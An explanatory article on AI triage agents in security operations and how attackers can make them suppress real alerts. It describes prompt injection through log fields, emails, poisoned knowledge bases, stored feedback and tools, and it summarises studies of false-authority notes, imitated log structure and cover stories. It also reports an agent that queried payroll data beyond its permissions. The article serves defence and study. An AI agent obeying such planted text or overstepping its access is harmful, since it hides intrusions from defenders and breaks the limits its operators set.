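# How AI agents in security operations can be misused to suppress alerts, misdirect investigations or trigger harmful responses

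## What does an AI triage agent do in a security operations centre?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Detection software raises far more alerts than there are attacks, so much of the daily work is deciding which alerts deserve attention. In about 2024, SOCs began to hand this triage to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that can read an alert, look up related records and reach a conclusion without a person directing each step. Some of these agents can close alerts themselves, and some can make changes to the organisation's computers and accounts. If an attacker misleads such an agent, or its owner gives it too many permissions, a real intrusion may be recorded as harmless, investigators may examine the wrong machine, or the defenders may shut down their own systems.

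### One login, from record to response

Suppose someone tries to log in to a payroll clerk's account late on a Sunday evening. Twenty-four attempts from the same unfamiliar internet address fail within 15 minutes, and then a login succeeds.

The login service records every login attempt. These records, together with the logs and metrics from every other monitored system, make up the organisation's telemetry. Most of it goes into the SIEM (security information and event management) system, a central log store that analysts can search. Laptops and servers usually run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software too, which records what programs do on the machine and can disconnect it from the network on command.

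Detection rules, not people, check telemetry as it arrives. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Perception è ora generalmente disponibile* (2026), an Italian blog post about a Microsoft security product, gives a simplified rule of the kind that would fire here. It counts failed network logins for each account and remote address in fifteen-minute windows, keeps counts above twenty, and matches them to successful logins on the same account. The clerk's account fits, so the rule raises an alert, a record that some activity may be an attack. The rule cannot distinguish a guessed password from a harmless case in which the clerk changed the password that afternoon, an old tablet at a relative's house kept retrying the saved one, and the clerk finally typed in the new one.

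Triage means working out which of those two explanations is right, and so whether the alert is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. An analyst would check whether the clerk had ever used that address, which device made the attempts, and what the account did after the login. A new inbox rule that hides messages about invoices would point strongly to fraud. The analyst then reaches a verdict, such as benign, suspicious or malicious.

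The analyst decides separately how to act on the verdict. They would normally close a benign alert, but for a malicious one they would choose a response action, a change that stops the attack, such as disabling the clerk's account. Many SOCs automate the routine part of this work with a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) system, which stores playbooks. A playbook is a sequence of automated steps that runs when an alert meets set conditions. For this alert, it might end the account's open sessions, force a password reset and open a help desk ticket.

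### What a wrong response costs

Response actions can target an identity, an endpoint such as a laptop or server, or a workload, meaning a running application, container or cloud service. Some have run without human involvement for years. Microsoft (2025) describes a function of its Defender security suite that has automatically isolated endpoints, disabled compromised accounts and blocked malicious addresses since 2023, within policy limits.

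Disabling a payroll clerk's account by mistake may delay the payroll by a day, but disabling a service account, which programs use to log in to each other, stops every program that depends on it. The range of harm is wider still for endpoints. Isolating a laptop keeps one person from working for some hours, while isolating a domain controller, the server that checks logins for a whole Windows network, can cause an outage across the organisation. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, a workshop paper on keeping response agents within safe limits, uses the domain controller as its leading example. Its workload example is an agent that notices high processor use on a server, misses the change record showing that maintenance is under way, and kills a backup process, causing data loss.

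Addington's hypothetical cases illustrate how an agent can identify an attack correctly and still respond badly. In one, an attacker is smuggling data through the organisation's DNS server, which translates names into network addresses. The agent blocks the server, which stops the attack but also makes the network unusable.

### From scripts to playbooks to agents

Addington divides SOC automation into three generations. In the 2000s, analysts wrote scripts in languages such as Bash, Python and Perl. These scripts needed constant maintenance and ran without information about the state of the systems they acted on. For example, a script that blocked any address after twenty failed logins would do so whether the address belonged to an attacker or a branch office.

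SOAR playbooks came next, which Addington dates from roughly 2015 to 2023. They let an analyst draw the steps as a flow chart and connect many tools to it, but a playbook fails when an attack departs from the path its writer foresaw. Agents that run a language model in a loop followed from 2024. The model reads the alert, chooses a query, reads the result, and repeats this until it reaches a conclusion or chooses an action. Unlike a playbook, the model can invent a fact, draw a bad inference, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the data it reads (indirect prompt injection).

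AI agents have not simply replaced older playbooks. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), a summary of announcements from the company's November conference, lists playbooks among the functions now generally available in Defender, alongside case management and data from other vendors, for people and agents to share. An agent's verdict can therefore enter a system where a lot of older automation is set up to act on verdicts.

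An agent chooses which checks to run, while a playbook can run only the ones its writer put there. In the login case, a playbook can check whether the address is on a list of known bad ones, or whether the country matches the clerk's home. An agent can notice that the device name in the failed attempts looks like an old tablet, search the help desk's tickets for a recent password change, find one, and conclude that the two facts together explain the alert, even though nobody wrote a rule for that combination. The agent also chooses when to stop investigating, which is probably the more consequential choice. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means that nobody can tell in advance which alerts the agent will close, whereas a flow chart would show this.

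### Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent

Microsoft's product is a good example because its documentation describes the permissions and workflow in detail. Microsoft introduced it in March 2025 as the Phishing Triage Agent, which only sorted suspicious emails reported by employees, and opened it to customers that August (cristinadagamah, 2025, *Announcing Public Preview*). In March 2026, Microsoft announced that it was extending the agent to identity and cloud alerts (cristinadagamah, 2026, *Security Copilot in Defender*). It added identity alerts because they are numerous and noisy. Password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords against many accounts, sets off so many alerts that real compromises are hard to spot. It added cloud alerts because, although there may be fewer of them, each takes longer to investigate and requires deep expertise.

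The agent starts automatically whenever Defender creates an alert of a type that the customer has switched on. Microsoft's documentation from spring 2026 lists one email alert, for messages that users report as malware or phishing, which was then the only generally available part. Three identity alerts were in preview, for password spray, an account compromised after a password spray, and an inbox rule that suggests business email fraud. More than fifty cloud alerts were also in preview, mostly about containers, which are packaged applications that run in isolation from one another. Several of the cloud alerts cover an intruder's attempts to interfere with monitoring, such as disabling security tools or tampering with logs. If the agent wrongly closes one of these, defenders could miss the interference and any later activity it hides.

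Once it starts, the agent assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident, the case file that groups related alerts, so that analysts can filter for its work. It then gathers evidence and classifies the alert as a true positive (a real threat) or a false positive (a false alarm). If the alert is a true positive, the agent leaves the incident open for an analyst. It resolves false positives without an approval step. Either way, it writes an explanation with a diagram of the steps it took, and an audit log keeps a record. For email alerts, analysts can also store corrections that influence later verdicts.

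Before the agent was introduced, Defender could already close alerts automatically through "tuning rules", which resolve alerts that match a fixed pattern. One built-in rule covers user-reported phishing. Customers must turn off the rules that cover the agent's alert types, because the agent does not triage alerts that have already been resolved. Organisations that used these rules have therefore replaced a fixed filter that an administrator could read with a separate judgement for each alert. That may well be an improvement, since a fixed filter resolves alerts without any examination of the evidence.

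To triage identity and cloud alerts, the agent needs permission to read Security Copilot (the Microsoft AI service it runs on), read basic security data and manage alerts. For email alerts, it also needs to read the messages and their metadata. Of these required permissions, only "Alerts (manage)" lets the agent change anything, so it can change alerts but can't directly disable an account or isolate a computer.

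Whether the agent has only those permissions depends on the identity the customer gives it. Microsoft recommends creating a dedicated agent identity, a kind of account made for AI agents, and assigning it a role with the permissions the agent needs. Customers can instead connect an ordinary user account, but the agent then inherits all of that account's permissions. If that account belongs to an administrator, the agent gets administrator rights, even if the required list does not include them. Microsoft advises customers who choose this option to set up a separate account with minimal permissions. It also advises a long expiry date, because the agent stops when its authentication expires. Two of Microsoft's own tools for time-limited access do not work with this option, so the account has to hold its rights permanently.

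A dedicated identity also separates the agent's permissions from any one administrator's credentials, so an attacker who steals those credentials can do less damage. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent* gives this advantage for a related product that triages alerts about insiders.

The published evidence on accuracy is thin. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that analysts working with the phishing agent caught up to 6.5 times more malicious emails than professional graders. By March 2026, cristinadagamah was reporting that the agent itself identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone, omitting both the "up to" and the analysts' part in the result. Both versions count threats found, but neither gives the share of closed alerts that were real attacks, which matters most for suppression.

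### Changes in autumn 2026

On November 17, 2026, Microsoft made a larger system, Microsoft Perception, generally available. It coordinates teams of agents that probe the organisation's defences, triage and investigate alerts, and repair weaknesses. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists four defensive agents among the parts now generally available, with integrations still in preview. Microsoft (2026) calls one of the four the Triage Agent but does not say outright whether it is the Security Alert Triage Agent under a new name.

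The agent can reach a verdict on about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, far more than the spring list covers. According to Spcnet.it, the figure comes from Microsoft's analysis of some 8 million real alerts and is an average, not a guarantee for any single customer. The figure does not measure how many alerts the agent closes or how many of its verdicts are right.

Two other changes affect what an agent's output can lead to. Customers can now use triggers to start the triage and investigation agents through playbooks, before any analyst has opened the alert. A separate Attack Investigation Agent investigates threats that triage has confirmed, reconstructs the attack and recommends a response, such as containing an account or isolating a device. On its product page for Perception, Microsoft promises least-privilege access and human approval before critical actions, but doesn't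 list which actions count as critical. The same page describes "actuators" through which agents can act on what they find. A verdict from the triage agent can now lead to a response action, even if the triage agent never acts on an account itself.

### How much gets closed

In August 2026, Intezer, which sells automated triage, published some of the few available figures on what automated triage does with its verdicts. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million SOC alerts and found roughly 73,000 that AI tools had triggered. A typical one occurs when a developer's coding agent opens a command shell or reads stored passwords during ordinary work, which resembles an intruder's behaviour.

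Intezer's platform handled these alerts without human involvement and judged 79.8% of them benign. It suppressed 81.7%, which in Fishbein's usage means it closed them automatically so that no analyst saw them. It escalated 5.4% to a person and flagged the remaining 12.9% for follow-up.

The first two numbers do not match. If the platform suppressed more alerts than it judged benign, at least 1.9% of the total, or some 1,400 alerts, were suppressed despite a verdict of suspicious or worse. Fishbein does not explain why. There may be a good reason, such as a customer's standing instruction to ignore a known tool, but the mismatch shows that the verdict and the response are separate decisions, and that the response can be wrong even when the verdict is right.

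These figures are a vendor's data about its own product, and they cover one unusually harmless class of alert that made up 0.43% of the total. Fishbein's own review classed 94.1% of these alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks, such as coding agents running with their safeguards off, and 0.02%, or about fifteen alerts, as real attacks. A platform that closed every alert would have missed only those fifteen attacks, so we can infer little from the high suppression rate about how the same platform would treat, for example, alerts about stolen passwords. Fishbein also does not report how many of the 5.8% were among the alerts that no analyst saw. The figures do show that at least one commercial system, in live use, closes about four in five alerts of a certain kind without an analyst seeing them.

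Closing an alert can let an attack continue, even though the permission to manage alerts looks minor next to permission to disable accounts or isolate servers, and a mistaken closure breaks nothing that anyone would notice that day. Suppose the payroll clerk's password really was guessed. If the agent closes the alert, nobody phones the clerk, no playbook resets the password, and the intruder stays logged in. The record still exists, with the agent's explanation attached, and an analyst could open it, but analysts work from the queue of open incidents and are unlikely to see it.

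## How could someone gain influence over the agent?

The agent in the payroll example could close the alert on a real break-in for three reasons. An intruder may have taken over the agent's account or software and closed the alert directly. The intruder may instead have left the agent itself alone but planted something for it to read, such as a false explanation for the failed logins. Or the agent may have made an ordinary mistake without anyone interfering, and the mistake did damage because the agent had permission to act on it.

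Each of these conditions needs a different remedy. Changing the agent's password locks out an intruder who stole it, but the agent will still read the same false explanation. Deleting that explanation doesn't remove the agent's access to systems it never needed.

Patel (2025), in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, describes a case of excessive permissions with no attacker involved. A large, unnamed financial firm gave its SOC an "AI analyst" that searched logs, summarised alerts and drafted tickets. During a phishing investigation, the agent queried human resources and payroll data to learn more about an employee. Nobody had approved this, and the firm found out only through an audit. Patel blames a vague prompt and overly broad access, and adds that pilot projects often give agents wide permissions that nobody later reviews. Anyone who misled this agent could also have used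 it to reach the payroll data.

### Eight routes to the agent

The table lists the routes roughly in order of the access they require.

| Route | What the attacker must already control | What the attacker can change | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged text | A connection to any public-facing service | The evidence for any alert that draws on the record | As long as the agent's searches return the record |
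| Files and emails | An email account, or a way to get a file onto a monitored machine | The verdict on that item and on related alerts | Usually one investigation |
| Knowledge base and case history | A document, ticket or case note that the agent searches | Background facts for every alert that retrieves the entry | Until someone finds and removes the entry |
| Stored feedback | An analyst's account, or emails that lead an honest analyst astray | Verdicts on similar alerts in future | Until an administrator rejects the lesson |
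| Connectors and tools | A tool's description, code or server | What the agent learns from a query, or what its actions really do | Until someone repairs or removes the tool |
| The agent's credentials | Its password, token or key | Anything the agent's permissions allow | Until the credential expires or someone revokes it |
| Insider | A job with access to the agent or its data | Lessons, documents, settings or permissions | Until a colleague notices and reverses the change |
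| Supplier or managed service | The supplier's updates, model or staff accounts | The agent's behaviour itself | Until the supplier fixes the fault and the fix reaches the customer |

### Text in the logs

Many login services record the username from each failed attempt, so anyone who can reach the login page can add text to the logs, including a sentence meant for the AI agent that will later read them. This is called indirect prompt injection, which means planting text in data that a language model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction or a trusted fact.

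An attacker can influence the agent through the data it reads because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the alert, the log records and the results of each search as one stream of text. Training makes the model more likely to follow the operator than a stray sentence in a log, but nothing enforces this. A SIEM, by contrast, stores a username as a string of characters and, barring a bug, never acts on its meaning. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the model's failure to separate instructions from data "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security.

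Web pages and documents can carry such text too, but *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) gives three reasons to treat logs as a separate case. An attacker who plants text on a web page needs someone to fetch it, whereas a SOC records whatever the attacker sends. Defenders also can't assume that most log content is innocent, because security logs exist to capture hostile activity. Finally, a single web request can carry both the attack and the text meant to explain it away.

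Removing the attacker's words from a log would also remove evidence that investigators need, because the field that holds the planted text may be the same one that reveals the attack. This makes filtering an unattractive defense for logs, although an email filter can discard a suspicious message with little loss.

Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker without credentials or inside access, who knows only that a language model reads the logs. This attacker can write to several log fields, including the requested web address, the text that identifies the browser, the names in DNS queries and attempted usernames. In their tests, text that imitated a security administrator's note or the log system's formatting worked much better than blunt commands to the model.

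They used synthetic logs, however, and a real pipeline may shorten or reformat a field before any agent reads it. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, catalogues which attacker-written fields survive ingestion into a working SIEM and tests whether they can steer the agents that read them. Seymour lists four things an attacker might gain: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, an agent that cannot reach any conclusion, and tool calls of the attacker's choosing.

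### Files and emails

An attacker can write more text in a file or email than in a username field. An outsider can reach Microsoft's triage agent just by sending an email that one recipient will report as suspicious. Other agents examine files from a machine where an alert went off, so the attacker must first get a file onto that machine.

These formats also make it easier to hide text from people. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called *ATLAS* (2026). It describes instructions hidden in tiny or background-coloured type, in a file's metadata and in the pixels of an image. An analyst who opens the same email to check the agent's verdict may see nothing odd. The catalogue also cites a 2025 Check Point Research report on malware containing a prompt injection intended to evade AI detection, so malware writers have at least begun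 to try this.

The effect of planted text normally ends with the investigation. It can last longer if the agent copies the text into its case notes, because those notes may be retrieved in a later investigation.

### The knowledge base and case history

In the payroll example, a help desk ticket about a password change could lead the agent to dismiss the failed logins as harmless. An attacker who could open a ticket in the clerk's name could supply that explanation in advance. The ticket would contain a false statement but no instructions, so a filter for commands to the model would not flag it.

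Many agents find such material through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. An attacker who can edit one document in the collection can tailor it so that a particular query retrieves it. MITRE also describes a subtler version, in which text inside a genuine document imitates a separate search result, with an invented title, author and date. Defenders can't delete the false result directly because it exists only as text within the genuine document.

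Case history can also mislead the agent, even without planted text. If the agent looks up how the SOC handled similar alerts, one wrong closure can lead it to close later alerts of the same kind, so an attacker may need to mislead it only once.

### Analyst feedback stored as lessons

Microsoft's agent stores analysts' corrections as lessons, which it applies to similar emails. Teaching it a lesson requires at least the agent's own permissions, so anyone who can do it can already close alerts. An attacker who has stolen an analyst's account could still benefit from teaching a lesson, because it keeps working after the analyst's password changes.

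Microsoft documents the steps from correction to lesson, and each guards against a different abuse:

- The analyst changes the classification and writes a reason. The feedback page keeps the reason with the analyst's name, so a bad correction can be traced, though nothing at this stage prevents it.
- The analyst chooses whether to use the feedback for teaching. Without this choice, an attacker could retrain the agent simply by provoking a lot of routine corrections.
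- The analyst requests an evaluation and sees a preview of the lesson. This guards against a narrow remark about one supplier's invoice turning into a rule about all invoices. Automatic checks also look for feedback that is irrelevant or conflicts with earlier feedback.
- The analyst approves the lesson by saving it. This should stop a malicious email from writing itself into the agent's memory. MITRE describes that attack on chatbots that add to their memories in the course of ordinary conversation.
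- The saved lesson appears on the feedback page beside the original wording, so an administrator can find it later and reject it.

Microsoft describes no second approver, so a dishonest analyst or someone using a stolen account can write the reason, accept the preview and save the lesson on their own.

An outside attacker may also be able to exploit an honest analyst. If the agent wrongly flags a series of harmless emails, the analyst may teach it to accept similar messages, and the attacker can then send a malicious one that fits the lesson. The analyst has the best chance to prevent this during the preview, but only by considering how an attacker could use the lesson as well as whether it is true of the email on the screen.

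The check for conflicts can also protect a bad lesson. When a second analyst tries to teach the agent the opposite, the system reports a conflict with the older feedback, and only a Security Administrator can reject that older feedback. Administrators also have to handle entries one at a time, so cleaning up after an account is stolen would be slow. The damage is limited because the agent uses a lesson as supporting evidence, not as a fixed rule, and because removing the agent deletes all its feedback.

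### Connectors and tools

Connectors link the agent to other systems, such as a threat intelligence service that rates internet addresses. An attacker who controls a connector can influence every investigation that uses it, and MITRE describes three ways to do so.

The attacker can alter the tool's description, which the model reads when deciding which tool to use. A malicious description can change how the agent uses its other tools, even if the agent never calls the tool it describes. The attacker can also make the tool return false results, such as a clean rating for the address behind the payroll logins, or alter the tool's code so that, for example, an email-sending tool sends a hidden copy elsewhere.

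Altered code works without persuading the model, so even a model that resisted every planted instruction would offer no protection against it. MITRE cites a real case in which a malicious email connector stole users' messages. It also warns that installed copies of a tool can keep causing harm after its publisher withdraws it. An attacker could do more harm when an agent that reads untrusted data also has tools that make changes.

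### The confused deputy

An outsider who plants text in a log has no permission to close alerts, but the agent that reads the log does. If the text tricks the agent into closing an alert, the agent is what computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy.

Hardy's deputy was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer at the company Tymshare. It had permission to write to files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

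In a SOC, the triage agent is the deputy, and the attacker borrows its permission to manage alerts. When planted text leads the agent to close an alert, every access check passes because an authorised identity has performed an authorised action. Tighter login rules for people would not help, since the attacker never logs in.

Hardy's remedy was to tie permission to the request. The user would have to hand over the right to write to a file along with its name, and the user had no such right to the billing file. This is harder to apply to triage, because an outsider's influence on an agent is spread throughout the evidence, while the compiler received the file name in a known place where it could check it. The agent also can't ignore what outsiders write, because its verdict has to depend on what an attacker did. A designer can still let outsiders' data count as evidence about an event without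 letting it authorise a closure.

### Credentials, insiders and suppliers

An attacker who has the agent's credentials does not need to trick it. MITRE notes that organisations often store an agent's keys and tokens in its configuration files, which are convenient but poorly protected. An intruder with the credentials of Microsoft's triage agent could close alerts directly, and the closures would probably look like the agent's work. Microsoft advises giving a connected user account a long expiry date, which can also keep a stolen credential useful.

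An attacker who can edit the agent's configuration can do more lasting harm. They could replace its standing instructions, point it to other knowledge sources or switch off a requirement for human approval, and the changes would affect every agent that shares the configuration. In Microsoft's product, a Security Administrator can pause the agent or stop it from handling certain types of alert. Those alerts would stay open for analysts rather than being hidden, but they would add to the backlog.

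An insider may already have the access that an outsider would have to steal. An analyst can teach the agent, an engineer can edit its knowledge base, and an administrator can widen its permissions. These are all normal tasks, so abuse is hard to recognise. Patel warns that some teams let agents update detection rules, labels and routing logic themselves, with less scrutiny than a firewall change would get. A hostile edit would be harder to spot among dozens of small automated ones.

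Suppliers control the model, the software and the updates, and the staff of a managed service may operate the agent on the customer's behalf. Customers tend to examine a component most closely before they adopt it. MITRE describes attackers who exploit this by publishing a sound version, waiting for people to rely on it and then releasing a malicious update. A compromised supplier can also affect many customers at once. The customer's main protection is to limit the agent's permissions, provided the supplier cannot change them.

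### Where the routes fall in OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

Two public catalogues cover most of these routes, but they deal with AI agents in general, so matching them to a SOC takes some judgement. OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, developed its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* with more than 100 specialists. OWASP (2025) released the 2026 edition in December 2025, and it still appears to be current. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of a separate list, for language model applications, along with a standard for controlling agents. The OWASP categories below follow the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

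The ATLAS entries come from the July 2026 release and are labeled by strength of evidence. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a "Feasible" technique as one that has worked in research, a "Demonstrated" technique as one that has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and a "Realized" technique as one that an attacker has used in a real incident.

| Route | Closest OWASP category | Closest ATLAS entry and label |
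|---|---|---|
| Logged text; files and emails | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | Indirect prompt injection (Demonstrated) |
| Knowledge base and case history | Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) | RAG Poisoning (Demonstrated) |
| Stored feedback | Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (Demonstrated) |
| Connectors and tools | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) | AI Agent Tool Poisoning (Realized) |
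| The agent's credentials | Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | Valid Accounts (Realized) |
| Insider | Depends on what the insider changes | Often Modify AI Agent Configuration (Demonstrated) |
| Supplier or managed service | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) | AI Supply Chain Compromise (Realized) |

All the routes labeled "Realized" require more access than sending a web request or an email. The labels cover AI systems of every kind, so attackers have not necessarily used those routes against a SOC. The real case of tool poisoning, for instance, involved stolen email. The labels also reflect published evidence more than difficulty. Opening a false help desk ticket takes little skill, but it probably fits best under AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, which MITRE rates only "Feasible". In that technique, a sound tool fetches bad data.

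ATLAS has no separate entry for the confused deputy. The closest is AI Agent Tool Invocation, which covers attackers who use an agent to reach tools they could not reach themselves. ATLAS does not cover an agent that does damage without an attacker, like the one at Patel's financial firm, because it catalogues what adversaries do. OWASP's list covers such cases under Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02), which includes agents that misuse legitimate tools because they have too many privileges.

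## How can real alerts be made to disappear?

Planted text helps an attacker only if it changes what the defenders do. One change an intruder would want is suppression, which means closing, downgrading or filtering out an alert so that no person examines it. In the payroll example, this could happen in four ways:

- The agent decides that the login was harmless and closes the alert, which is a false benign verdict.
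- The agent leaves the alert open but omits the successful login from its summary, and an analyst who reads only the summary moves on. (A summary that alters the facts can also misdirect an investigation, as the next section explains.)
- The agent never reaches a verdict, and the software around it treats the case as finished.
- The agent, or a person who relies on it, creates a lasting rule that hides every alert of this kind, including alerts about later attacks.

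### Attacks that agents dismiss by mistake

Agents dismiss many alerts about real attacks even when nobody tries to mislead them. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network data, including an attack, through a working SIEM. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 one alert at a time and let it search the SIEM before dismissing or escalating the alert. They tested five workflows, from a quick single pass to three separate investigations with a majority vote. The best workflow dismissed 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

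These rates do not mean that agents would miss 40% of intrusions. A rule that fires on a web server error raised 187 of the 225 alerts, and a human analyst might also dismiss one such error on its own.

One of the five agent approaches searched repeatedly, reading each result before searching again. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, but the agents often treated it as a reason to close the alert. An intruder who deletes logs, or works where few logs exist, could therefore benefit without writing any text for the agent to read.

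Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that may dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing the alert. One agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, barely more than the 18% that were attacks. However, they had designed it around failures on the same alerts they tested it on, so it may do less well on others.

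Newer models make the same kind of mistake. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a 200-person company with systems modelled on Google's and gave the resulting alerts to two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and a version of the current Gemini 4. Both removed about 90% of the false alarms. But of the 39 attacks that had raised alerts, flash-lite closed every alert for 17 (44%) and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%), removing those attacks from the analysts' queue.

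### Planted text in log records

Pandey and Bhujang measured how much planted text adds to such errors. They wrote four classes of text:

- direct commands to ignore earlier instructions
- false authority, such as a note that claims to come from a security administrator
- imitation of the log system's own structure, so that the record appears to end and a verdict appears to follow
- commands dressed up to look like encoded data

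They tried each class on three tasks: labelling a record, summarising it and recommending a response. They compared four setups. The first had no defence. The second marked each log field and told the model that field contents were untrusted. The third added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the marked fields, dropped the filter and limited the answer to a fixed set of outputs.

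That makes 48 conditions. Each used 200 synthetic records, of which 120 were malicious and carried planted text in one field. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows the share of malicious records for which the attack succeeded. It omits the imitation of encoded data, which failed in all twelve of its conditions.

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Marked fields | Phrase filter | Fixed outputs |
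|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Direct command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Direct command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response | Direct command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Response | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
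| Response | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The zeros in the labelling rows serve as a rough control. The model never labelled a malicious record benign when the planted text was a crude command, so it could recognise these attacks. Almost all of the 68% result for false authority is therefore due to the planted text. A SOC that tested its agent only with crude commands would have concluded that the agent was safe.

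A simulator that Pandey and Bhujang had calibrated to earlier research was an even worse guide. It predicted that direct commands would suppress 92% of malicious records in the undefended labelling task, but they actually suppressed none.

Averaged over all tasks and all four classes of text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed outputs. These averages understate the risk in every setup, because half of the attacks hardly ever worked and an attacker would soon stop using them. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%.

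Fixed outputs had the best average of the defences but were not the best against every attack. For labelling, false authority succeeded 33% of the time with fixed outputs and only 15% with marked fields alone, a gap that chance would not easily produce with 120 records. Fixed outputs limit what the model can write but not what it reads, so a false note can still lead it to pick "benign" from the permitted list.

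### Why a check for "benign" labels misses spoiled summaries

Software that flags any malicious record the agent has called benign would work for labelling, where a successful attack produces that word, but it can miss attacks on summaries. In the summary task with no defence, imitated structure spoiled 96% of the summaries, while the rate of explicit benign labels was 0%. The model usually left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act.

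Pandey and Bhujang give an example in which a summary described an obvious attack on a database as routine application traffic. The summary contained the word "benign", so searching its full text for that word would have caught it, but the same search would miss a summary that merely omits the attack. A better check would start from the alert, list the facts that triggered it and confirm that each one appears in the summary. For the payroll clerk, those facts would be the twenty-four failures, the unfamiliar address and the successful login.

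### Do the results hold for other models?

Pandey and Bhujang tested one small, older model on artificial logs. The model could not search for more evidence, and their attacker could not learn from failed attempts. Their percentages are therefore not reliable estimates of the rates for a product on sale today.

A larger study, *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), found even higher attack success rates. It tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. That figure covers four goals (hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output), so it does not measure suppression alone. Attacks that split planted text across several log entries, which lets it pass filters that examine one entry at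 a time, succeeded 76.4% of the time. Combining input filtering, firmer instructions and output checks cut successful attacks by 90.4%, with 8.4% still succeeding.

Planted text can also become less effective when the model reads more material alongside it. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs in which five small open models summarised web logs, one or more of which carried text meant to insert an attacker's contact address into the summary. When one log was poisoned, the text succeeded in 60.4% of runs with ten logs and in none with fifty, although the model received the poisoned log every time. The test measured whether models obeyed planted text, not whether they suppressed alerts. Still, a triage agent that narrows its search to a few relevant records creates the conditions that favoured the attacker.

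The analyst's own request can matter as much as the choice of model. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, Nakajima attacked an agent that examines compromised computers. The planted text imitated the boundary between two tool results and then claimed an administrator's authority, combining the two methods that had worked for Pandey and Bhujang. Nakajima tested four models with four requests each, running 50 trials of every combination. One open model, Qwen3-235B, hid the malicious item in every trial when the request asked for a concise evaluation, but in none when the request set out the steps and demanded a strict format.

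The strict request brought three of the models to 0% and the fourth, gpt-oss-120B, to 12%. These results favour fixed outputs more than the table above does, but the format alone may not explain them. Nakajima's strict request also required reasons and indicators of attack and fixed the agent's task in advance, whereas Pandey and Bhujang constrained the answer afterwards.

For current models, the best evidence comes from Canale. Canale first planted fixed, command-like strings in the fields an attacker could write. These strings caused Flash-lite to close one attack and Gemini 4 to close none. Canale then had a second language model act as the attacker, writing text for those fields, seeing the verdict and trying again. The versions that worked were cover stories with no commands, such as a claim that a suspicious debugging tool belonged to an approved emergency repair.

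On the first attempt, a cover story made flash-lite close 22% of the attacks it had otherwise kept open, and Gemini 4 close 17%. Flash-lite's rate rose to 56% within eight attempts, while Gemini 4's stayed at 17% through four. The first-attempt figures are probably more realistic because a real intruder would rarely see the agent's verdict, although they might infer something about it from how long their access lasts.

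Gemini 4 closed the alerts for 4 of the 28 attacks in this test without any planted text. Cover stories led it to close 17% of the remaining 24, or about 4 more, which roughly doubled the number of attacks it missed. Like a false help desk ticket, the cover stories contain no instructions, so telling the model to treat log fields as data does not stop them. An approved emergency repair should lead an agent to close an alert if the repair is real, so the agent would have to check the claim against a change record that the attacker cannot edit.

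### An intrusion that raises five alerts

A single wrong verdict may not hide an intrusion, because an intruder who logs in, explores the network and copies files can set off several alerts. Suppose an intrusion sets off five alerts, and the agent wrongly closes each with probability 0.68, the rate for false authority without defenses.

If the five errors are independent, the chance that all five alerts disappear is 0.68^5, or about 15%. At least one alert would reach an analyst the other 85% of the time. But if the errors have a common cause, so that the agent accepts the attacker's story for all five alerts or for none, all five disappear 68% of the time. This is the maximum, because all five can't disappear more often than any one of them does. Real cases should usually fall between these two figures.

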